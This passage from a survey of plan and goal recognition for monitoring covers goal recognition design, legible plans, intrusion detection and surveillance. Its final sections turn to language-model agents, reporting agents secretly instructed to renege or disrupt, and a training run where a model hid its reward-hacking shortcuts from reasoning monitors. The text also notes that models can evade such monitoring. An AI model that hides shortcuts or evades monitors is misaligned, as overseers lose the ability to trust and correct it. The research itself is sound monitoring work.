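The result depends heavily on agents being efficient. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, allow passengers up to two extra steps. A passenger can then walk up the hall, step sideways and back, and still reach either gate within the limit, which makes the wcd 6. The single barrier no longer reduces it, but three barriers bring it to 0. An observer without sensors in some cells may need extra sensors as well as barriers. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024),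 in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, trained a model to predict the wcd for agents that are not optimal. Their experiments with people confirmed that the redesigned environments made goals easier to recognise.

Focusing on the worst case can also hide useful changes. Suppose three goals are equally likely and each becomes clear only after six steps. A barrier that reveals the first goal immediately but does not affect the other two cuts the average from 6 to 4 but leaves the wcd at 6. Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021), in *Active Goal Recognition Design*, argue that the observer should also consider how much of the journey will remain once it knows the goal. Their observer changes the environment while the agent is moving, so it may not be able to reach the best place for a barrier in time.

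A monitor that needs to know the agent's plan, not just its goal, has a harder task. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes a stricter measure, the length of the longest opening shared by two different plans, even if they lead to the same goal. In the airport, this is four steps with or without the barrier, because two passengers on their way to L can take the same first four steps and then finish in a different order. The barrier therefore lets the monitor identify the gate immediately, but it doesn't help the monitor identify the route any sooner.

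To redesign an environment, a designer must control it and know which goals people may have in it. If a passenger turned left at the barrier to reach a shop that was not on the list of goals, the observer would wrongly conclude after one step that the passenger was going to gate L.

### Agents that choose legible plans

A cooperative agent can make its goal clear without any change to the environment by following a *legible* plan, which helps an observer distinguish the agent's goal from the alternatives. On the grid with L, M and R, an agent heading for R can start with two steps up or two steps to the right. Both routes take six steps, but starting to the right is more legible.

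Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a way to find such plans with existing planning programs. The method has four steps:

1. Generate up to 200 different plans for the agent's true goal.
2. After each step of each plan, calculate what probabilities an observer would give the candidate goals.
3. Score each plan by how close these probabilities are, on average, to certainty about the true goal.
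4. Subtract a penalty for the plan's length, and choose the plan with the highest score.

The simulated observer uses the same ratio as Vered, Kaminka and Biham, which divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan for a goal by the cost of the lowest-cost plan for that goal that includes the observed actions. It makes each goal's probability proportional to e^(ratio/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates the probability on the goals with the highest ratios. After two steps to the right, the ratios are 1 for R, 6/10 for L and 4/8 for M. With τ = 0.2, R's probability is 0.82. After two steps up, all three ratios are 1, so R's probability is only a third.

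The agent also has to account for what the observer knows. In the paper's example, a robot searches a building while its commander tracks it on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The robot chooses a route that looks unambiguous on the commander's map, even though that route crosses obstacles.

Legibility often costs more than it does on the small grid. The tests covered nine sets of planning problems. The table shows five of them, for an observer that saw every action, and compares each chosen plan with the cheapest one:

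| Problems | Legibility, no length penalty | Length | Legibility, penalty of 0.01 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | × 1.43 | × 1.26 | × 1.16 | × 1.11 |
| Logistics | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
| Blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
| Grid | × 1.03 | × 1.35 | × 1.00 | × 1.22 |
| Intrusion | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

Without a penalty, some plans for the blocks and logistics problems repeated loops of actions just to make the goal more obvious. A penalty of 0.1 removed nearly all the extra length and nearly all the gain in legibility.

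The scores come from the same kind of simulated observer that the method uses to choose its plans, so they don't show whether people would find the plans clearer. Persiani and Hellström leave that to future work. They cite earlier experiments by Dragan and colleagues in which legible movements made a robot arm easier for people to work with.

In a team, a scout that flew differently under F (fly the route) and W would become a key agent for that pair of plans, much as it would by broadcasting its plan. A deceptive agent could use the same calculation to choose the least legible plan, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) studies both aims for robots with several observers. Even a cooperative agent can be misread if its goal is not on the observer's list. If the commander considers only the building's rooms as possible destinations, a robot returning to a charging point in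 the corridor will appear to be heading for one of the rooms, whichever route it takes.

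## Where plan recognition is used for monitoring

The people who built the helicopter and evacuation teams had already written the plans that a monitor had to recognise. An observer of hackers, drivers or airport passengers does not have their plans, so somebody has to write a plan library, learn one from recordings or generate one with a planner. The source of the library largely determines how likely it is to contain the true plan.

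### Computer intrusion

Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, adapted their earlier model of pending actions to a hacker who hides some steps. The observer receives reports of actions on a computer and of changes in its state, such as the deletion of its logs. Geib and Goldman wrote a small library by hand, with three possible goals:

- Theft: scan the system for weaknesses, break in, gain full control, export the data and clean up.
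- Vandalism: scan, break in, alter a web page and clean up.
- Information: scan the system.

Suppose the observer sees a hacker gain full control but has no report of a break-in. A recogniser that expected to see every action would reject all three goals. Geib and Goldman's program instead infers that a scan and a break-in took place unseen, because the library requires both. It also infers actions from their effects, which are often harder for an attacker to hide. If the logs disappear, for example, it infers that somebody cleaned up, even if no report mentions it.

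In their main example, the observer sees only a break-in and the deletion of the logs, and allows for up to three hidden actions. Two are necessary, a scan before the break-in and a clean-up before the deletion. The third is optional, which leaves nine possible sequences:

| Hidden actions | Sequences | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and clean-up only | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| A second scan as well | 4 | Any two goals at once |
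| Gaining full control as well | 2 | Theft |
| Altering a web page as well | 2 | Vandalism |

Theft and vandalism are equally likely, and either one combined with information-gathering is much less likely. The observer now knows that the hacker wants more than information, but not whether to protect the data or the website.

The limit on hidden actions can make the observer's set of hypotheses incomplete. With a limit of two, an observer that sees only a break-in concludes that the hacker cannot yet have exported any data, because exporting is the fourth step of theft and three steps would have to be hidden. That conclusion is wrong if the hacker hid the scan, the gaining of control and the export. Geib and Goldman suggest raising the limit in stages or replacing it with a probability for each number of hidden actions. Their program also assumes that every report is true, which they acknowledge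 is questionable when the agent is hostile.

The paper works through examples but does not measure how many attacks the program would catch. Geib and Goldman (2006) patented the method in *Probabilistic goal recognition system and method incorporating inferred unobserved actions*. Honeywell, where both worked, holds the patent, but this does not show that anyone deployed the method.

A handwritten library of attacks also covers only the attacks its author thought of. *Planning to Discover and Counteract Attacks* (Kichkaylo, Ryutov and colleagues, 2010) describes planning tools that help security analysts explore possible attack plans. A planner can find combinations of steps that nobody has listed, as long as its model includes the weakness the attacker uses.

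Attackers are also rare. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* studies detection in a simulated population where a few hostile agents operate covertly among many harmless ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 is hostile, and a recogniser flags 99% of hostile users and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million users, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

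Ranking by probability alone would hide most attacks. Avrahami-Zilberbrand gives the example of a sequence of Unix commands that fits both a common harmless plan and a rare plan to take down the computer system. Ranking by expected cost, as described earlier, could put the attack first.

### Surveillance of public places

*Towards Dynamic Tracking of Multi-Agents Teams* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) distinguishes two ways of using a plan library to find suspicious behaviour. In *explicit recognition*, the library contains suspicious plans, and a match raises an alarm. Geib and Goldman's hacker library is an example. In *implicit recognition*, the method described earlier, the library contains normal behaviour, and the system raises an alarm when no plan in the library matches the observed behaviour.

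The observer may miss an attack that is missing from an explicit library, or raise a false alarm about an innocent person whose normal activity is missing from an implicit one. The earlier tests of implicit recognition used libraries learned from recorded walking paths and did not take place in a working security system.

The 2007 paper applies the idea to groups. An observer with cameras in an airport does not know who is travelling with whom, so it cannot use YOYO, which needs a list of teams. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's method runs SBR for each passenger and puts passengers with the same matching plans in the same group. It splits a group when its members start to behave differently from each other, and merges groups when their behaviour becomes the same again.

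In their example, 25 passengers have just put their bags through the X-ray machine. Twenty-four go on to the gate and one does not. The method treats somebody as suspicious if two conditions hold:

- The person has been apart from the group for *k* consecutive observations.
- The rest of the group is *m* times as large as the part that left.

With *k* = 3 and *m* = 10, the observer would flag the lone passenger after three observations. It would do the same to somebody who stopped for coffee. Raising *k* would spare the coffee drinker but give a real attacker more time. The paper leaves both numbers to the designer of each application and reports no experiments.

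A split in one of these groups is also weaker evidence of an anomaly than a split in the teams in the earlier theorems. Passengers in a security line behave alike because they are all catching flights, and none of them has agreed to stay with the others. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka accept that a split is not necessarily an anomaly. Conversely, the monitor would not notice two accomplices who do what everyone else does.

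### Traffic and driving

Pynadath and Wellman's 1995 traffic model uses a car's lane, speed and turn signals, and the positions of the cars around it. Its library is a fixed list of manoeuvres: staying in lane, moving one or two lanes to either side, and passing. It treats entering and leaving the highway as special cases of changing lanes. The model also includes the driver's preferred speed and intended exit.

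In their worked example, the observer is driving in the middle lane of three, and the car behind moves into the right lane. Its driver may be about to pass on the right or may simply want the slower lane:

| What the observer knows | Passing | Moving one lane right |
|---|---|---|
| The car behind has moved right | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| A car on the observer's left also blocks that side | 0.53 | 0.46 |
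| There are no other cars nearby | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Each row adds to the information in the row above. Drivers in the model prefer to pass on the left, so a simple lane change ranks higher in the first row. When a car blocks the left, the driver has a reason to pass on the right, and the ranking reverses even though the driver has done nothing new.

The most likely plan does not always give the most likely next position. In the second row, the driver is probably passing, but the car will probably still be in the right lane at the next step, with a probability of 0.51. A driver who has decided to pass may have to wait for a gap. An observer that wanted to move right would need the probability of the car's next position.

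The observed lane change reduces the probability of every other manoeuvre in the model to zero, except leaving the highway. The model does not include swerving around debris and moving straight back, so it would classify such a swerve as a pass or a lane change. Pynadath and Wellman assumed perfect sensors and illustrated the model with calculated examples, but did not test it on real traffic.

Later goal-based prediction for automated cars often takes its candidate goals from the road map. At a junction, each exit is a possible goal for another car, and the predictor compares that car's movements with a sensible route to each exit. The list is nearly complete for drivers who are following the road, but it can omit goals such as making a U-turn or stopping to let out a passenger. The automated car can choose a speed that is safe whichever exit the other driver takes, so it does not have to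 settle on one goal. This also protects it from some goals that are missing from the list.

### Homes, cockpits and classrooms

A monitor in an older person's home usually relies on motion detectors, door contacts and similar sensors, so it must infer activities from their readings. Its plan library can describe everyday tasks in general or the resident's own routine. A general library may miss personal habits, while one learned from the resident includes them but goes out of date when the resident becomes ill, starts a new medicine or has a guest. A carer would want to know about some of these changes.

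An empty set of hypotheses is useful in home monitoring, but a carer cannot decide from it alone how to respond, because a fall and a visit from a grandchild can both produce behaviour that fits no plan. Missing actions may help more. If the resident fills a kettle and then does nothing for an hour, a recogniser based on pending actions can treat the delay as evidence that something has interrupted the plan. This inference fails if the resident made the tea out of the sensors' range.

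An assistant to pilots has better information because it can read the aircraft's controls directly and draw much of its plan library from the flight plan and written procedures. The crew also want the assistant to understand them, so it can ask which procedure they are following when two look alike. The library is most likely to lack the crew's true plan in an emergency that the procedures do not cover, which is also when a wrong guess would distract them most. The RESC results described earlier do not show how well such an assistant would work, because RESC's simulated pilots tracked opponents and did not assist a human crew.

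Educational software records every action without sensor errors, but students' plans are hard to recognise because students explore and make mistakes. A plan library that contains only correct solutions will omit the misguided plan that a teacher most needs to see. The studies of VirtualLabs and TinkerPlots tested recognisers on libraries or logs from these programs. They measured the number of explanations, the computing time or the number of questions, but did not test whether recognition helped students learn.

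### Reviewing a team after the event

Some monitors do not need to infer plans. Kaminka and Tambe wrote Teamore (TEAmwork MOnitoring REview) to examine their simulated soccer teams after a game. It reads each player's execution trace, which records the plan the player was following at every moment, so the set of hypotheses for each player always contains only the true plan.

Teamore calculates the *average time to agreement*, the average length of a switch in a game. A switch begins when one member changes plan and ends when the whole sub-team agrees again. The average is 0 if members always change plans together, and 6,000 ticks, the length of a game, if they disagree throughout.

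The defenders' results, given earlier, showed that messages helped the 1997 team more than the 1998 team. The goalkeeping sub-teams, each made up of a goalkeeper and two close defenders, show the same pattern. The last two rows give the average goal difference against a fixed opponent, which beat both teams on average:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalkeeping sub-team, ticks | 32.8 | 5.8 |
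| 1998 goalkeeping sub-team, ticks | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| 1997 team, goal difference | −4.36 | −3.38 |
| 1998 team, goal difference | −2.13 | −1.53 |

Kaminka and Tambe conclude that the 1998 team could do without messages fairly safely if sending them used up valuable resources. Removing messages had a statistically significant effect on the 1997 team's goal difference (p = 0.032) but not on the 1998 team's (p = 0.13). However, the 1998 team still did 0.6 goals worse per game without messages, and the lack of significance does not show that removing them had no effect.

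The average time to agreement also does not reflect how often a team changes plans. A team that switches plans 100 times and takes 6 ticks to agree each time spends 600 ticks in disagreement. A team that switches 10 times and takes 30 ticks each time spends only 300, although its average is five times as high. A team can also agree quickly on a bad plan, so the goal difference is a useful check.

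Kaminka and Tambe suggest that similar reviews could help sports coaches and military trainers. Human players leave no record of the plans in their heads, so a review of their teamwork would have to go back to plan recognition, which is uncertain.

### Software agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment service. A monitor can usually see the messages, the tool calls and their results. This record is more exact than camera footage, but it does not show the agent's goal. An agent that opens a customer's file may be answering the customer's question or collecting data for someone else.

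Little published work infers such an agent's goal from its tool calls. *Position* (2026), which argues for testing AI agents through their behaviour, describes sequences of actions as perhaps the most direct evidence of an agent's strategy. It says that people can interpret these sequences, but slowly and subjectively, and that automated methods are still needed.

One obstacle is that goal inference needs a model of how goals lead to actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that classical methods for learning goals from behaviour assume that the agent acts optimally. Later methods allow for some randomness but still rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses, and the paper considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. It also discusses evidence that an agent's mistaken beliefs limit what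 its behaviour can reveal about its goals. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread a name looks the same as one that meant to delete that file.

Even with data designed for the purpose, goal inference can be difficult. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports how often four recognisers ranked the true goal first as they saw more of an agent's path. The table gives the results for the recogniser that did best, called BDI:

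| Share of path seen | Familiar agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 36% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 60% |
| 100% | 56% | 57% |

The recogniser did about as well on new agents as on familiar ones, which is encouraging for a monitor that must often handle new agents. But it chose the wrong goal more than 40% of the time, even when given the whole path. Its input was the agents' paths rather than records of tool calls, so the percentages do not apply directly to a software monitor.

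Other monitors do not try to infer the agent's goals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded messages and tool calls against rules written in temporal logic. Some rules apply to a single call, while others depend on earlier events, such as a rule about where the agent got the name of the person it is about to pay. The paper tests its rules offline on recorded runs.

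A rule of this kind can stop a suspicious payment without identifying the agent's reason for attempting it. It needs no plan library, but it catches only the behavior it describes, so an agent could break no rule and still do the wrong task. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) calls this failure "wrong-goal execution" and tries to prevent it by inferring the intended goal before the agent receives its tools, asking for clarification if the goal is ambiguous. This reduces misunderstandings at the start but does not show whether the agent's later actions serve that goal.

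### Teams of language-model agents

The closest recent counterpart to the helicopter tests is an experiment with simulated cooks. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put four language-model agents in a shared kitchen, where each had an assigned role and they had 180 seconds to make as many soups as possible. In most conditions, hidden instructions made one agent misbehave about 30% of the time in one of three ways:

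- The Reneger promised to do one thing and did another.
- The Misallocator did useful work that belonged to its teammates.
- The Disruptor left half-finished ingredients on inconvenient tables.

The other agents could see the chat and everyone's recent actions. They had no library of bad plans, but the assigned roles gave them an expectation of what each teammate should be doing. The Misallocator's fault resembles a breach of mutual exclusion, since it takes on a job that somebody else already has. The researchers ran 720 episodes on three kitchen layouts. The table shows how often at least one message met each standard:

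| Misbehaving agent | Blamed the right agent | Also described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% |

The teams nearly always ended up blaming the Disruptor, but they noticed its effects about 30 actions later than those of the other two and rarely explained what was wrong. After detection, performance recovered measurably with the Reneger but not clearly with the Disruptor. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to whether one message both names the agent and describes the problem. But they did not control what the messages contained, and the Disruptor's damage may have been harder to repair.

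An automatic rule also prompted the agents to consider a correction when it detected signs of trouble, such as a stalled pot, but the prompt did not include the cause. Agents without such a prompt might take longer to notice the problem.

Half of the episodes used instructions for closer monitoring, which told agents to identify who was causing a problem. These instructions helped against the Disruptor but cut output by 37.5% in teams where nobody was misbehaving. Even if they added as many soups in a team with a Disruptor as they lost in a normal team, they would increase total output only if more than half of all teams contained a Disruptor.

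Other tools, like Teamore, review teams after a run. *InconLens* (2026) helps people find out why a team of language-model agents behaves differently when it repeats a task, and focuses on how the agents coordinate. Repeated runs can expose a coordination problem that would not show up in a single run, but the diagnosis comes too late to save the run in which the problem occurred. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites related systems, including LumiMAS for real-time monitoring of teams and VerifyMAS for finding which agent caused a failure. Judging by their titles, many of these systems look for failures and their causes rather than infer what each agent is trying to do.

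*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) measures disagreement in another way. Several agents decide whether to keep or remove an item of content, and each writes down its reasons. The method averages the similarity in meaning between these explanations over all pairs of agents. It can therefore detect when two agents reached the same decision for different reasons, which comparing only their decisions would miss. Its results depend on the written reasons, which the paper treats as justifications the observer can examine, not as proofs.

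### Why a stated intention is weak evidence

A monitor might avoid plan recognition by asking a language-model agent what it intends to do, or by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. But in the kitchen experiment, the Reneger might tell its teammates that it would handle the pot and then go elsewhere. Its teammates could detect this only by comparing what it said with what it did.

The Reneger had instructions to mislead, but ordinary training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety for one of its models, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's account of a small training run that was not part of any released model. During this run,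 a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended, accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning.

During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

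The change matters most when the reasoning looks innocent. Suppose that a model takes a shortcut in 20% of tasks and never mentions one that it did not take. At the start of the run, the probability of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none would be

0.2 × 0.112 / (0.2 × 0.112 + 0.8) = 0.027.

With the final figure of 0.364, it would be 0.083. A monitor that relied on silence would be wrong about three times as often, and it could not detect the change from the reasoning alone.

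Written reasoning is still useful. In both cases, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts, and an admission is strong evidence that it took one. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, thezvi writes that the released model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but this lowers its performance on hard tasks. A monitor can therefore treat the reasoning as one more observation, with its own probability of being false or incomplete, and check it against the tool calls.

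Actions can mislead too, as work on deceptive path planning shows. But an agent that wants to steal data must read the data and send it somewhere, no matter what it writes. The agent cannot skip these steps, which are called landmarks of the goal, although it may be able to disguise them or carry them out where the monitor cannot see.

### Whether a fixed library could cover these agents

The helicopter example needed four team plans, and the evacuation program had about 40. A general-purpose agent with 20 tools can make ten calls in 20¹⁰ different sequences, about ten trillion, not counting the inputs to each call. A plan tree can summarise many sequences, so this number alone does not rule out a plan library. The greater difficulty is that users can request tasks no designer foresaw. An agent that can write and run programs can also create new tools for itself.

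A plan library may be practical for a narrow agent. A bank's assistant that can only check balances, replace cards and dispute payments has a short list of legitimate tasks, and a designer could describe the tool calls that each one requires. The monitor could then use implicit recognition and raise an alarm when a sequence of calls fits none of these tasks. It would still miss an agent that disputed a payment on behalf of the wrong person, because the sequence would look normal.

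A planner-based recogniser, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, needs candidate goals and a model of the possible actions, but no list of plans. Designers could write such a model for a payment service, where each call has definite effects, but it would be much harder to write one for a tool that runs any program the agent writes. The imitation method of Elhadad and colleagues needs no model of actions, but it requires recorded examples of behaviour for every candidate goal.

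Language models could also act as the recogniser and suggest goals that nobody had listed. The experiments in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* did not test this, because the prompt supplied the candidates. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* comes closer, since it asks models to describe in words what the user of a website or phone was trying to do. An open-ended description can name an unexpected goal, but nothing guarantees that the true goal is among the answers. Two differently worded descriptions can also refer to the same goal, which makes it harder to compare the goals of team members.

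A designer could instead add "some plan not in the library" to every agent's set, which would make monitoring complete by definition. But all the sets would then share a plan, as they do when an observer always returns the whole library, so the optimistic test would never raise an alarm. If the monitor treated any two agents' unlisted plans as different, it could raise false alarms about agents that had agreed on a new plan. To detect disagreement without false alarms, it would need other evidence of whether the unlisted plans were the same, such as a shared record of the task the agents had accepted.
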